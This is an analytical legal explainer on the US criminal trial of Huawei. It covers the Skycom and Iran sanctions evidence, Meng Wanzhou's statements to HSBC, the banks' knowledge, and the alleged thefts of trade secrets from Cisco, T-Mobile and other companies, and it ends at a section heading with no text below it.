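Huawei maintained that Skycom was an independent business partner, which would mean that Huawei had described the relationship truthfully and could say the payments were Skycom's responsibility. If Huawei controlled Skycom, that description was false, and it was much easier to prove that Huawei had caused the payments.

In 2007 Huawei's parent company owned Skycom through a subsidiary. That November, the subsidiary transferred its Skycom shares to another company, supposedly a third party, which prosecutors alleged Huawei also controlled. Meng joined Skycom's board about three months later and stayed until April 2009. Her seat alone does not prove control, because companies sometimes put their own people on a partner's board, but it is odd that she joined so soon after Huawei had supposedly given up its shares.

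Reuters reported on Huawei's relationship with Skycom in 2012 and 2013, and the criminal case rests partly on that reporting, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters reported that Skycom had offered Iran's largest mobile operator at least €1.3 million of embargoed Hewlett-Packard computer equipment in 2010. It also revealed that Meng had served on Skycom's board. Huawei denied that Skycom was its subsidiary, and its representatives repeated the denial to banks.

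Investigators later found a file of "suggested talking points" on an electronic device that Meng had carried through New York's Kennedy airport in early 2014. It described Skycom as an agent for Huawei's products and said that Huawei had "ceased to hold Skycom shares". The file's location in the device's memory suggested that someone might have deleted it. People delete files for many reasons, and an innocent company would also prepare an executive for questions about bad press. But the talking points do show that Huawei had settled on an account of Skycom and wanted its executives to repeat it.

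The Skycom engineer who told the jury that he had really worked for Huawei was born in Tehran and later became a US citizen, according to Law360's *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*. Prosecutors had dropped the two sanctions counts about a US citizen's work in Iran, but his testimony was still useful. It could not prove who owned Skycom's shares, but it was evidence of who gave the orders, which mattered to all the counts about banks.

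Money was a harder subject for the prosecution. The October testimony about Skycom and Huawei's American payroll concerned a money trail, "or lack thereof", as Law360 put it. A missing trail probably helped Huawei most against the racketeering charge, in which prosecutors alleged that it had put criminal income back into its business, including in the United States. It helped less on the other counts, because a parent can control a subsidiary in Iran without using its income to pay staff in Texas or California, and the sanctions offence was complete once an American bank had cleared an Iranian payment.

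### Meng's presentation to HSBC

HSBC had good reason to worry about Reuters' reports. In December 2012 it had agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle a US investigation into its own sanctions violations and weak anti-money-laundering controls. The settlement included a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, so another problem with Iran could have been very expensive.

Meng asked for a meeting with an HSBC executive in June 2013, and it took place on 22 August. She spoke in Chinese and used Chinese slides. The executive asked for an English version, which HSBC received on 3 September. In the 2020 indictment, prosecutors quoted five statements from the slides and called all of them false:

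- Huawei operated in Iran "in strict compliance with applicable laws, regulations and sanctions".
- Huawei had never provided technology for monitoring communications, tracking users or filtering media in Iran, and never would.
- Its dealings with Skycom were "normal business cooperation".
- Meng had joined Skycom's board to help Huawei understand Skycom's performance and to strengthen its compliance.
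- Huawei's subsidiaries in "sensitive countries" would not have accounts or do business with HSBC.

The last statement has had less attention than the one about Skycom, but it bears directly on the payments. A bank told that no such subsidiary used its services would have less reason to search its accounts for Iranian business. If Skycom was really a Huawei subsidiary, HSBC was already clearing dollar payments for one.

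The executive testified about the meeting at trial, saying that Meng's assurances had led him to think Huawei's business in Iran was aboveboard, according to Law360's *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*. His testimony helped the prosecution because it was evidence that Meng had made the statements, and it suggested that they could affect the bank's decisions. He had an interest in saying so, since admitting that he had known the truth would have meant admitting to serious misconduct, but the slides did not depend on his memory.

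### An admission that Huawei did not make itself

The 2021 agreement that let Meng leave Canada included a statement of facts in which she acknowledged lying to a bank about Huawei's compliance with sanctions and export controls. She also agreed that Huawei had controlled Skycom's operations in Iran, that Skycom's local head was a Huawei employee and that Skycom's staff believed they worked for Huawei. The engineer's testimony to the jury five years later closely matched that last point.

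Prosecutors wanted to use the statement against Huawei. Meng was in China, out of their reach, and Huawei had not signed her agreement. The company argued that it had a right to remain silent whatever she had said, and that it needed a chance to question her. Judge Donnelly rejected both arguments in a ruling filed on 16 June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *Huawei CFO Meng’s admissions can be used against company at criminal trial*, 2026).

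Courts normally exclude a statement made outside the trial if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The federal rules of evidence make an exception for a party's own statements. For a company, these can include what an employee says about a matter within their job while still employed, and what someone else says if the company adopts it as true. Donnelly's reasons fit both kinds of statement. She pointed out that Meng "was – and is still" Huawei's chief financial officer, that the statement was about her work, and that Huawei had adopted it.

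The rule depends on the subject of the statement, and Meng was describing a presentation she had given to one of Huawei's banks on the company's behalf. There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because she signed the statement to end her own prosecution after almost three years on bail. Her interests were therefore not the same as the company's, and it is hard to describe making a personal deal with prosecutors as part of a finance chief's job. But Huawei kept her in that job, which a company would not normally do if it thought she had falsely accused it of breaking the law. Huawei could answer that it was standing by an executive who had been through an ordeal.

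The jury heard the statement on 7 October. MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial* reports that Leigh Ann Sweeney, an FBI agent on the case in 2017 who later became a lawyer, read it aloud. The headline goes a little far, since Meng admitted making false statements but pleaded not guilty to the charges, and no court convicted her of bank fraud. Her admission still covered the hardest parts of the prosecution's case, because she had made the presentation herself and her statement dealt with both the truth about Skycom and what HSBC had heard.

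### Did the banks already know?

Huawei mainly argued that it had not deceived anyone. In November its lawyers showed the jury a large set of documents suggesting that lenders, including HSBC and Standard Chartered, knew well about its business in Iran, according to Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*. In Huawei's account, the banks had understood the risk, wanted its business, and were treated as victims only when prosecutors needed victims for their case. Shortly before the trial, a Huawei spokesperson had called the government's overall narrative "demonstrably false".

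Meng's lawyers had made this argument in her extradition case in 2021, when they tried to use internal HSBC documents to show that bank staff had known about Huawei's control of Skycom. The Canadian judge refused to admit the documents. Because an extradition judge does not decide guilt, the Brooklyn jury was the first to consider the argument as a defence to the charges.

Some of the prosecution's evidence helped Huawei. MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports* covers testimony from senior bankers about what happened after the press linked Huawei to surveillance equipment in Iran. Both banks asked about the reports, or at least received Huawei's denials, and then kept the company as a client. The defence could argue that the banks had seen the warnings and made a commercial choice, while prosecutors could argue that Huawei's denials had persuaded them.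 The decision fits both accounts, so it matters exactly what each bank knew at the time.

The most detailed public account of this kind of evidence concerns a third bank, BNP Paribas. Two of its former employees testified on 8 October, according to *華為案續審3證人出庭作證* (2026) in the newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily). One of them, Romain Brante, handled the European business of Huawei and other Asian companies from Paris between 2010 and 2014. He said Huawei told the bank twice in 2013 that it had limited its business in Iran and was obeying international sanctions.

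Pierre Gourain, who led the bank's sanctions advice team from 2016 to 2018, said it reviewed each client every one to five years, depending on risk, but reports that a client had broken sanctions would trigger an extra review. Relationship managers were supposed to follow the news and ask the client about it. The bank's rules were often stricter than the law, and clients outside the United States also had to follow its policy on US sanctions. If a client broke the bank's rules, it could withdraw some services or end the relationship. Huawei had written in a 2014 questionnaire that it complied with American and European rules and that Iran provided a tiny share of its revenue.

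Huawei's lawyers got some useful answers out of this testimony, 星島日報 reports:

- Huawei had volunteered information about its business with six countries under sanctions.
- The bank's 2014 guidelines set no limit on the share of a client's revenue that could come from such countries.
- The compliance department had not contacted Huawei directly, and its review depended mainly on information from the client.
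- The bank went on doing business with Huawei afterwards.

The first two points support the defence. A company that lists its dealings with six sanctioned countries does not appear to be hiding all of them, and a bank with no revenue limit was evidently willing to accept some such business. The third point probably hurts Huawei more than it helps, because false answers were more likely to affect the bank's decision if it depended on its client for information. Gourain also took up his post two years after the 2014 review, so he was probably explaining the bank's records and procedures rather than remembering the decision.

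In 2014, BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to moving billions of dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The defence could use this history to suggest that bankers had tolerated sanctions violations, and prosecutors could use it to show why a truthful answer about Iran would have mattered so much by then.

The larger weakness in the defence is that HSBC could have known about Huawei's "business in Iran" without knowing about Skycom. Huawei never hid that it had customers in Iran, and Meng's slides discussed them. Prosecutors accused it of hiding that Skycom was effectively part of Huawei and that its Iranian business was using the bank's dollar services. A document about Huawei's sales in Tehran would not contradict this. An email in which a senior HSBC banker described Skycom as a Huawei subsidiary with an account at the bank would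 damage the prosecution's case far more, especially if that banker had approved the payments.

### When the victim knows the truth

A customer who lies to a bank may be guilty of fraud even if there is strong evidence that the bank knew the truth. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material but that prosecutors need not prove that the victim relied on it. A statement is usually material if it had a natural tendency to influence the victim's decision or could have influenced it.

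A bank's knowledge can still matter as evidence. If the bank knew everything and kept doing business with the defendant, the jury may doubt that the truth would have changed the bank's decision. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a civil case about false claims for government money, when it said that paying a claim in full despite actual knowledge of a violation is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. A defendant's openness can also be evidence against intent to deceive, since people do not usually try to deceive a bank about facts they have already disclosed to it.

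Huawei also faces the question of whose knowledge counts as the bank's. In *United States v. Saks* (1992), the federal appeals court covering Texas held that the victim of bank fraud is the institution, not its officers, so a cooperative manager who knows the truth cannot give a customer permission to deceive the bank. The decision does not bind courts in New York, but its reasoning is persuasive, because otherwise a corrupt employee's knowledge could be a defence to a fraud he took part in. The reasoning would be harder to apply if the bank's top executives and compliance department had all known.

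If prosecutors kept the wording of the 2020 indictment, the two bank fraud counts that reached the jury specifically concerned HSBC's American subsidiary. The HSBC managers who handled Huawei's account worked for other parts of the group, so what a banker in Asia knew about Skycom did not necessarily reach the people clearing payments in the United States. The wire fraud counts covered several banks and their subsidiaries, so evidence about Standard Chartered and BNP Paribas was more relevant to those counts.

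A bank's knowledge is a weak defence to the sanctions counts. OFAC's licence requirement protects US foreign policy, not banks, and a bank cannot waive it. If an American bank had knowingly cleared money for Iran, it might have been guilty alongside Huawei. The documents could help Huawei only by suggesting that it had acted openly because it thought the payments were lawful. That argument is hard to reconcile with Meng's admission that she had lied about compliance.

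The jury convicted Huawei on every bank and sanctions count it considered, so all twelve jurors must have rejected this defence in some form. The verdict does not show whether they decided that the banks did not know about Skycom, or that some bankers knew but the lies were still material.

It also does not settle how much Huawei gained. *華為美國官司慘敗！10項刑事指控成立 伊朗秘密交易、竊取技術全曝光* (李, 2026), published by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, reported that the Justice Department said after the trial that Huawei had used false statements to obtain billions of dollars in financial resources. That is much more than the $100 million of Skycom transactions because it seems to include banking services for Huawei's whole business. The larger figure makes sense only if the banks would have reduced or ended those services had they known the truth. HSBC ended its relationship with Huawei in 2017 because of concerns about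 risk, but that was four years after Reuters published its reports. A separate issue for the appeal is whether access to banking services is the kind of property that fraud law protects.

### Surveillance in Iran

Prosecutors alleged in the 2020 indictment that Huawei had installed equipment in Iran that the authorities used to monitor, identify and detain protesters during the 2009 demonstrations in Tehran. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2011 on Huawei's role in Iranian surveillance, the company replied that "we have no involvement in any type of monitoring and filtering activities". A Huawei senior vice president told Congress in September 2012 that the company had never provided equipment to the Iranian government.

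Parham Baheshti, the prosecution's first witness, supported part of this account. He had hoped that Huawei would help bring the internet to small Iranian cities, but he came to believe that its staff "didn't seem to care about that", Neumeister reports. He also described a sales pitch for technology to analyse Iranians' behaviour online, which contradicts the picture of a company that sold only ordinary network equipment. But the pitch does not prove that Huawei delivered the technology, let alone that the police used it to find protesters. Heberlig had also warned the jury about unreliable witnesses in his opening statement.

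No count charged Huawei with surveillance or espionage, although The Jerusalem Post's headline *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud* lists espionage among the convictions. The surveillance allegations mattered because Huawei had denied them to banks and officials. In the 2020 indictment, prosecutors made them part of the factual basis for all eight bank, sanctions and laundering-related counts that ended in convictions. If Huawei had sold monitoring technology in Iran, one of the statements on Meng's slides was false, and it concerned something a bank would want to know.

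The jury did not have to decide what Huawei's equipment did in 2009 to convict the company. The false statements about Skycom could support the fraud counts on their own, and the sanctions counts required only unlicensed banking services. After the verdict, Joseph Nocella, the US attorney in Brooklyn, referred to Huawei's "yearslong collaboration with sanctioned entities in Iran" in a statement published by the US Department of Justice. The jurors may have agreed with him, but their verdicts do not establish what the equipment did.

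### North Korea

The allegations about North Korea were a smaller part of the charges. Prosecutors said Huawei had worked on numerous telecommunications projects there since at least 2008 while telling banks that it had not. In March 2013, for example, employees told one bank that Huawei had no business in the country. The company had also given Congress a chart showing about $19 million of sales to North Korea by distributors and resellers in 2008 and 2009, but no involvement by Huawei itself.

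The indictment describes internal documents that seem to contradict these denials. Huawei used code names for sanctioned countries, such as "A2" for Iran and "A9" for North Korea, but not for countries like Canada. Shipping instructions from 2013 told a supplier to leave Huawei's logo off goods going to North Korea. Code names are legal, and a company might use them to be discreet about lawful business in an unpopular country. The missing logo is more suspicious because it would have hidden Huawei's involvement from people who saw the shipment.

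The 2020 indictment included Huawei's alleged lies to banks about North Korea in three counts, but prosecutors did not charge the company with breaking sanctions on that country. The jury acquitted Huawei on two of the counts, racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice, and convicted it on the third, conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing OFAC's work. The evidence about Iran could have been enough for that conviction, so the convictions establish much less about North Korea than about Skycom's dollar transactions.

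## What trade secrets was Huawei accused of conspiring to steal?

In the remaining two guilty verdicts, the jury convicted all four companies of conspiring to steal trade secrets and conspiring to defraud technology companies by wire. In the 2020 indictment, prosecutors described episodes involving six other companies between 2000 and 2018, and the strength of the evidence varied widely. In one, a neutral expert had found copied Cisco code in Huawei's router software. In another, a Huawei engineer photographed circuits at a trade show, which prosecutors themselves called only an attempted theft.

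### What counts as a trade secret

Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Act covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, including designs, methods and computer code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and its value must come from not being generally known to, or readily discoverable by proper means by, other people who could profit from it. Until 2016 the test referred to what "the public" knew. Under the present wording, a technique familiar to every router engineer is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

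In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court counted reverse engineering, such as buying a product and taking it apart, among the fair and honest ways to learn a secret. A company that sells routers therefore can't claim as a trade secret anything a buyer sees on switching one on. If the company owns the copyright in that material, copying it may be copyright infringement, but it isn't trade secret theft.

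For a theft conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress widened that last requirement in December 2012, after the appeals court for New York overturned the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who took trading software that the bank never planned to sell (*United States v. Aleynikov*). The change helped prosecutors with T-Mobile's phone-testing robot, which was also an internal tool. The worst of the alleged conduct in T-Mobile's laboratory took place in May 2013, after the change.

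### Does the secret have to be real?

Several federal appeals courts have held that the government can prove a conspiracy to steal trade secrets without proving that the information really was a trade secret, which it must do on a charge of completed theft. The leading case is *United States v. Hsu* (1998), in which an undercover FBI agent offered to help a Taiwanese company's employees obtain the process for making the cancer drug Taxol. The defendants asked to see the documents in full so they could argue that the contents were not secret. The appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that this argument was no defence, because people can conspire to steal something they only believe to be a trade secret. It worried that victims would otherwise have to reveal their secrets to get a would-be thief convicted.

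The appeals court covering Ohio took the same view in *United States v. Yang* (2002). Neither ruling binds a court in Brooklyn, but general conspiracy law supports the same view. The crime is the agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003) that a conspiracy does not end merely because its goal has become impossible.

Prosecutors drafted the Huawei charges to fit this rule. They alleged both that the material the companies took included trade secrets and that the companies "believed" it did. That makes it harder for the defence to win by showing that some document was public. Secrecy still matters as evidence of what people believed. An engineer who uses a colleague's badge to get into a locked laboratory is more likely to think he is stealing than one who downloads a manual from an open website.

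The wire fraud conspiracy charge did not require a trade secret. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that fraud law protects confidential business information as property. If Huawei's employees agreed to obtain a partner's confidential slides by lying about their plans, that could support a conviction even if the slides did not qualify as trade secrets.

### Matching the numbers to the names

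The 2020 indictment refers to the victims only as Companies 1 to 6. Sisak and Neumeister report that, according to court records, the victims included Cisco Systems, Motorola Solutions, T-Mobile, Quintel USA and Fujitsu. The technologies, locations and lawsuits in the indictment make it fairly easy to match those names to Companies 1 to 5. Company 6 was almost certainly CNEX Labs, a Californian developer of storage technology that fought Huawei in a Texas court over some of the same events.

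| Number | Company | Main period | Technology | Defendants involved, as alleged in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cisco | 2000–2003 | Router source code, commands and manuals | Huawei, Futurewei |
| 2 | Motorola | 2000–2003 | Specifications for a mobile base station | Huawei |
| 3 | Fujitsu | July 2004 | Circuits of a networking device | Huawei |
| 4 | Quintel | From 2009 | Mobile network antennas | Huawei, Futurewei |
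| 5 | T-Mobile | 2012–2014 | Robot for testing phones | Huawei, Huawei Device, Huawei Device USA |
| 6 | CNEX Labs | 2013–2018 | Design of solid-state drives | Huawei |

Prosecutors connected Huawei Device and Huawei Device USA only with T-Mobile's robot, and Futurewei only with Cisco and Quintel. The jury convicted all three subsidiaries, so it probably accepted much of the T-Mobile allegation and at least one of the other two. The verdict sheet does not prove this, however, and testimony about other incidents may have counted against Futurewei. The U.S. Department of Justice had highlighted the same three episodes when it announced the charges in 2020, listing router source code, antenna technology and robotics as the fields in which Huawei had actually obtained non-public material.

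### Cisco's router software

Prosecutors alleged that from about 2000 Huawei and Futurewei hired or tried to hire Cisco employees and directed them to take source code, the text programmers write, from the operating system of Cisco's internet routers. Huawei allegedly also took the manuals and the system of typed commands for controlling the routers. Futurewei sold the resulting routers in the United States from April to December 2002, advertising them as cheaper versions of Cisco's. In the indictment, the US Department of Justice called them "essentially direct copies".

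In December 2002, Cisco complained to senior Huawei executives, including the founder, Ren Zhengfei. After about a month of negotiation, Huawei agreed to replace some of the code and recall the affected products from the American market. Huawei's lawyer Brian Heberlig told the jury that the company had also offered to replace its own routers with Cisco's.

Prosecutors alleged that during the recall, Huawei and Futurewei wiped the memory of returned routers and shipped them to China before Cisco could examine them. They also alleged that Futurewei tried to erase the code remotely from routers that customers still had. The wiping had an innocent explanation, since Huawei had promised to remove Cisco's code. But Cisco sued in January 2003, and a company facing a lawsuit over copied code normally has to preserve the copies.

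During that lawsuit, a Huawei executive vice president declared that the code had come from a third party, which prosecutors called a lie. The two sides agreed to let a neutral expert compare small portions of their source code, taken from routers that Huawei said it had already cleaned up. The expert found two of Huawei's routines (short sequences of program instructions) substantially similar to Cisco's or derived from them, and wrote of one that "the conclusion is unescapable" that Huawei had misappropriated it. The expert also agreed with Cisco that Huawei had copied parts of four other routines. A Huawei senior vice president nevertheless told Congress in 2012 that a review of the code had found no infringement.

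Brian Jacklin, a former technical marketing engineer at Cisco, testified to the jury about the commands. In 2002 he examined a factory-packed Huawei 3640 router, a model number that Cisco also used. According to 星島日報, he said that the router's commands, their arrangement and the help text closely resembled Cisco's, and that the router included several protocols (sets of rules that devices follow to exchange data) belonging to Cisco.

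Huawei's lawyers replied that many of the commands came from open industry standards, and that anyone who bought a router could list them by typing a question mark. Jacklin had looked only at the 2002 version and did not know whether Huawei had changed the commands in 2003, as the defence said it had.

The question mark argument is a good one for the commands, because customers have to see them to operate a router. It does not apply to source code, which Cisco did not give its customers, and the argument about open standards does not account for Cisco's own protocols. By the closing arguments, Heberlig had accepted that employees copied Cisco code and was disputing what this proved about the company.

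### Motorola's base station and Fujitsu's booth

The Motorola episode centres on an engineer with more than 40 patents. According to an internal email from October 2001, Ren had asked him to join Huawei the year before. He had refused out of consideration for his team of more than ten people, but wanted to work with Huawei on some products. He continued to meet Ren and other executives in China.

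In March 2003, a few weeks after one such meeting, he emailed Ren and another Huawei employee a 50-page specification for a Motorola base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. He described it as the material "you asked" for. Every page was marked as Motorola's confidential property, and the cover prohibited disclosure outside the company.

An email delivering a marked document to Huawei's founder, Ren, is unusually direct evidence, but it does not show exactly what he had asked for or that Huawei used the document. Prosecutors still decided, days before the trial, not to rely on Company 2 for the racketeering charge. That decision may not have removed the episode from the trade secrets count, and Motorola's inclusion on the Associated Press list suggests that the episode remained at least part of the background.

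The theft allegation involving Fujitsu was weaker. In July 2004, someone caught a Huawei employee photographing the circuits of a networking device after hours at Fujitsu's booth at a Chicago trade show. In a statement published by Reuters, Huawei called him "a junior engineer who had never traveled to the United States before". His later résumé listed a senior post and a start date of 1997, which undermined the description of him as junior. But it also listed an end date of July 2004, which supported the defence's claim that Huawei got rid of offenders.

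Whether the circuits were secret depends on how Fujitsu sold the device. If any customer could buy one and take off the cover, the circuits were hardly secret, but those inside a prototype might have been. The night visit and the "Weihua" badge suggest that the engineer knew he was doing wrong, but a conspiracy takes at least two people, so prosecutors needed other evidence that somebody at Huawei had agreed to it.

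### Quintel's antennas

Quintel had a technique for improving reception between mobile phones and network antennas, and in 2009 it hoped to do business with Huawei. Futurewei signed a non-disclosure agreement that September, promising not to use Quintel's confidential information for its own benefit. Quintel presented the technology to both companies on 21 September, with every slide marked "Commercial In Confidence", and later answered further questions from a Futurewei engineer.

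On the day of the presentation, a Huawei employee wrote to that engineer expressing interest in the technology. In two emails in late October, the engineer told colleagues that he was also very interested and had some ideas about how to implement it. On 30 October, less than six weeks after the presentation, Futurewei filed a provisional patent application that prosecutors said relied largely on Quintel's information.

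Jurors saw evidence suggesting that a Huawei engineer had used Quintel's information in a patent application during the joint venture talks, according to Law360's *Huawei Used Joint Venture Talks For IP Heist, Jury Hears*. The non-disclosure agreement restricted the use of Quintel's confidential information, even as a starting point for the engineer's own ideas. Filing for a patent made the matter worse because an application claims the invention, and the patent office eventually publishes most full applications, which ends the secrecy of any information in them.

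Prosecutors alleged that Huawei earned about $22 million between 2009 and 2016 from products containing Quintel's technology. This was a small amount for Huawei, but the indictment contains no such figure for the other companies.

### T-Mobile's robot

T-Mobile used a robot to test phones before it sold them. In May 2012 Huawei Device USA asked to buy or license the system, and T-Mobile refused. Huawei and its Chinese phone subsidiary then began developing their own robot. From August, T-Mobile let selected employees of Huawei Device USA into its robot laboratory near Seattle under confidentiality agreements.

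Most of the instructions in the emails came from China. In November 2012 a Huawei engineer asked an American colleague for the details "we need to build our own robot system", and attached a list of questions about hardware and software. The colleague replied that he had asked the people with access to write down what they knew. Over the next two months the American staff sent photographs from inside the laboratory. In January 2013 they suggested that Huawei send its own engineer.

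The visiting engineer came in May and described the purpose of his trip as "reconnaissance" and obtaining measurements. On 13 and 14 May, employees of Huawei Device USA used their badges to let him in. T-Mobile's staff found him and escorted him out, but he had already taken photographs and notes, which he emailed to colleagues. On 29 May, an employee of the subsidiary took a robot arm away in a laptop bag. T-Mobile discovered the loss and got the arm back, but the engineer had measured it first and sent the results to China.

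Huawei Device USA gave T-Mobile an investigation report in August. It described the May events as "isolated incidents" and the engineer's conduct as a "moment of indiscretion". An employee also told T-Mobile that there were few emails about the robot, when there were many. In May 2014 Huawei wrote to T-Mobile that it had disciplined those involved and did not condone their actions.

Heberlig conceded at trial that two employees had acted wrongly. That concession covers the incidents involving the badge and the bag, but not the months of requests from engineers in China who wanted to build a competing machine. The argument that the information was not secret is also weaker for the robot than for Cisco's commands, because T-Mobile did not sell the robot and had refused to license it to Huawei.

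### Did the storage company stay in the case?

The allegations about CNEX are the most recent and among the most elaborate in the indictment. A Huawei presentation from about 2015 listed "countermeasures" against the company, including hiring its staff to cause "internal turmoil". That June, CNEX's leaders gave a talk in Shenzhen on the architecture of solid-state drives. Huawei then asked for the slides, promising to keep them confidential and not to share them with a subsidiary developing a competing product. But it allegedly passed them to that subsidiary's engineers as soon as they arrived.

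Prosecutors also alleged that Huawei got help from a professor at a Chinese university. In December 2016 he signed a contract to develop storage software for Huawei and asked CNEX for a circuit board containing its chip, supposedly for research. CNEX, which did not know about the contract, licensed him a board on condition that he keep the technology to himself. He gave Huawei his test results, the product number and the name of the Chinese distributor. Huawei tried at least twice to buy a board from the distributor, which refused to sell without CNEX's consent.

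American authorities arrested Mao Bo, a professor at Xiamen University, in 2019 over events that match this account. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FBI, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges. His case therefore gave them little proof of a scheme to steal trade secrets.

CNEX was probably no longer among the victims at trial. It is the only one of the six missing from Sisak and Neumeister's list for the Associated Press, and Huawei's statement on the verdict mentioned five trade secret disputes. Neither fact is conclusive. Sisak and Neumeister wrote that the victims "included" the five they named, and Huawei may have been counting lawsuits, since CNEX had sued it but Fujitsu apparently had not. If prosecutors did drop CNEX, they gave up the most recent alleged thefts, and most of the remaining events were more than a decade old.

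They also introduced at least one incident from outside the six. A former Huawei engineer described a colleague's boast about Amazon's patented code, which left the engineer shocked and upset, according to Law360's *Huawei Ripped Off Amazon Cloud Platform IP, Jury Hears*. The word "patented" complicates the trade secrets count. A patent publishes an invention in return for a temporary monopoly, so using the invention without permission is infringement, not theft of a secret, although the underlying code can remain confidential.

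### Bonuses for competitors' information

Prosecutors alleged that Huawei launched a formal programme in 2013 to pay employees for confidential information from competitors. Rewards depended on the information's value. Employees were supposed to post the information on an internal website or, if it was especially sensitive, send it by encrypted email to a special mailbox. A "competition management group" reviewed the submissions and awarded monthly bonuses. Twice a year, the regional divisions that supplied the most valuable information could win a prize. Employees in the United States received a memorandum about the programme.

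Companies routinely collect information about competitors, and a reward for a useful brochure would be lawful. The encrypted mailbox is harder to explain, because employees would not need encryption to submit that kind of material. If prosecutors described the documents accurately, the programme is also the best evidence against the idea that a few rogue employees were responsible, since a company does not set up a review group and a pay scale for conduct it is trying to stop.

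In the separate Seattle indictment, prosecutors said the programme was launched in July 2013, about six weeks after the robot arm left T-Mobile's laboratory. It therefore cannot have motivated that incident or the earlier ones at Cisco, Motorola, Fujitsu and Quintel. Only the later part of the CNEX affair came after the launch. Prosecutors could still have used the programme, more indirectly, to show the jury what Huawei's management was willing to encourage.

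The Seattle indictment also described an email in which Huawei's American human resources department told staff that such behaviour was against its policies in the United States. This suggests that at least some managers objected. But the department also said that such a programme might be normal in some other countries, so the email did not cancel the programme.

Public reports of the trial add little about the bonus programme. Neither Neumeister's account of the closing arguments nor his and Sisak's account of the verdict mentions it or any employee who received a payment under it. The programme's existence on paper is therefore much better documented than its effects, and it remains unclear whether anyone collected a bonus for a stolen trade secret.

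### Huawei's answers to the theft allegations

On the public material, Heberlig argued that "you can't steal a secret that isn't a secret". This argument is strongest for Cisco's commands and perhaps for Fujitsu's circuits. Prosecutors could point to the confidentiality agreements with Quintel and T-Mobile and to Motorola's markings. They could also rely on the belief rule, under which the conspiracy charge could survive if the conspirators wrongly believed the information was secret, and a Huawei engineer who had to get information past a locked door evidently did not think it was public.

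The defence also presented studying competitors' products as normal industry practice. Jacklin's testimony supported this, because he said that Cisco itself bought competitors' routers, tested them and read their public materials, and that its salespeople used the results to help improve Cisco's products. The prosecution's case was about how Huawei got its information. Although a company can lawfully buy a competitor's router, it is illegal to direct the competitor's employees to bring its source code with them. The CNEX allegation falls partly between the two, because Huawei tried to buy a board from the distributor, but prosecutors said it used information that the professor had promised to keep confidential.

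Heberlig said Huawei had reprimanded or fired employees found to have done wrong. Prosecutors had anticipated this defense in the indictment, alleging that Huawei blamed "purportedly rogue low-level employees" whenever it was caught. The T-Mobile emails support the prosecutors' account, because they show employees in America answering requests from the parent company. Firing people afterwards may show that a company has changed its mind about their conduct or wants to limit the damage, but it doesn't undo an agreement that already existed.

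Finally, Heberlig told the jury that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees over the years, with 75% going to American companies. This was a fair reply to the claim that Huawei had built its whole business on theft, but it is much less useful against a particular accusation. Licence fees in telecoms mostly pay for the use of patents, which are public, and they do not buy access to another company's laboratory. The prosecution could most naturally reply with the robot, which was photographed and measured after T-Mobile declined Huawei's request for a licence.

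### Were these just old civil disputes?

Huawei responded to the verdict by describing the trade secret allegations as five civil matters resolved long ago. The statement, reproduced in full by 超角度 (2026) in *华为声明*, also says that no court has ever found that Huawei wilfully infringed intellectual property, or ordered it to pay damages for stealing trade secrets. The civil cases support part of Huawei's statement.

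In June 2003, a Texas judge granted Cisco a preliminary injunction that barred Huawei from using some of the disputed material while the lawsuit continued. Cisco dropped the case in July 2004, after Huawei had changed its commands, manuals and parts of its code. The case never went to trial, so there was no final finding for either side, but Ren told the FBI in a 2007 interview that Huawei had "won".

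Motorola added Huawei in 2010 to a case about its former engineers, then withdrew the claims in April 2011 as part of a settlement. Huawei had by then sued to stop Motorola from passing Huawei's confidential information to Nokia Siemens Networks, which was buying Motorola's network business. Motorola paid Huawei an undisclosed sum to resolve that dispute. Quintel sued Huawei in Texas in 2015, and the parties settled before trial.

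In May 2017, a Seattle jury awarded T-Mobile $4.8 million for breach of contract. The jury also found that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's trade secrets, but it awarded no damages for this and found that the misappropriation was not "willful and malicious". Two years later, a Texas jury found that Huawei had misappropriated CNEX's trade secrets and also awarded no damages. Huawei had started that lawsuit by accusing CNEX of stealing from it, and the jury rejected Huawei's trade secret claim.

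Huawei's sentence about damages is therefore accurate, but it omits that two juries found misappropriation. The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026) summarises the other claim as "no finding of willful misappropriation", and that narrower claim is consistent with the T-Mobile verdict. The Chinese wording is harder to defend because it covers intellectual property in general. In August 2018 a federal jury in Texas found that Huawei had wilfully infringed five patents held by the licensing company PanOptis, and awarded about $10.6 million. Huawei could say that a jury's finding is not a court's, but few readers would understand the statement that way.

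The T-Mobile finding also matters less to the criminal case than Huawei implied. "Willful and malicious" is the test for extra damages under Washington state's trade secrets law. The Brooklyn jury had to decide whether the companies knowingly agreed to steal trade secrets, which does not require malice. The federal government was not a party to T-Mobile's lawsuit, so the result did not bind it. Nor did any of the settlements, because a victim cannot settle a criminal charge on the government's behalf.

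## What did the racketeering and obstruction charges allege, and what do the acquittals mean?

Prosecutors made their largest claim in the racketeering charge, accusing Huawei, Huawei Device USA and Futurewei of agreeing to put the income from two decades of crime back into Huawei's business. The much narrower obstruction charge concerned what Huawei and Huawei Device USA did after learning in 2017 that they were under investigation. The jury acquitted the defendants on both charges.

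### How racketeering conspiracy works

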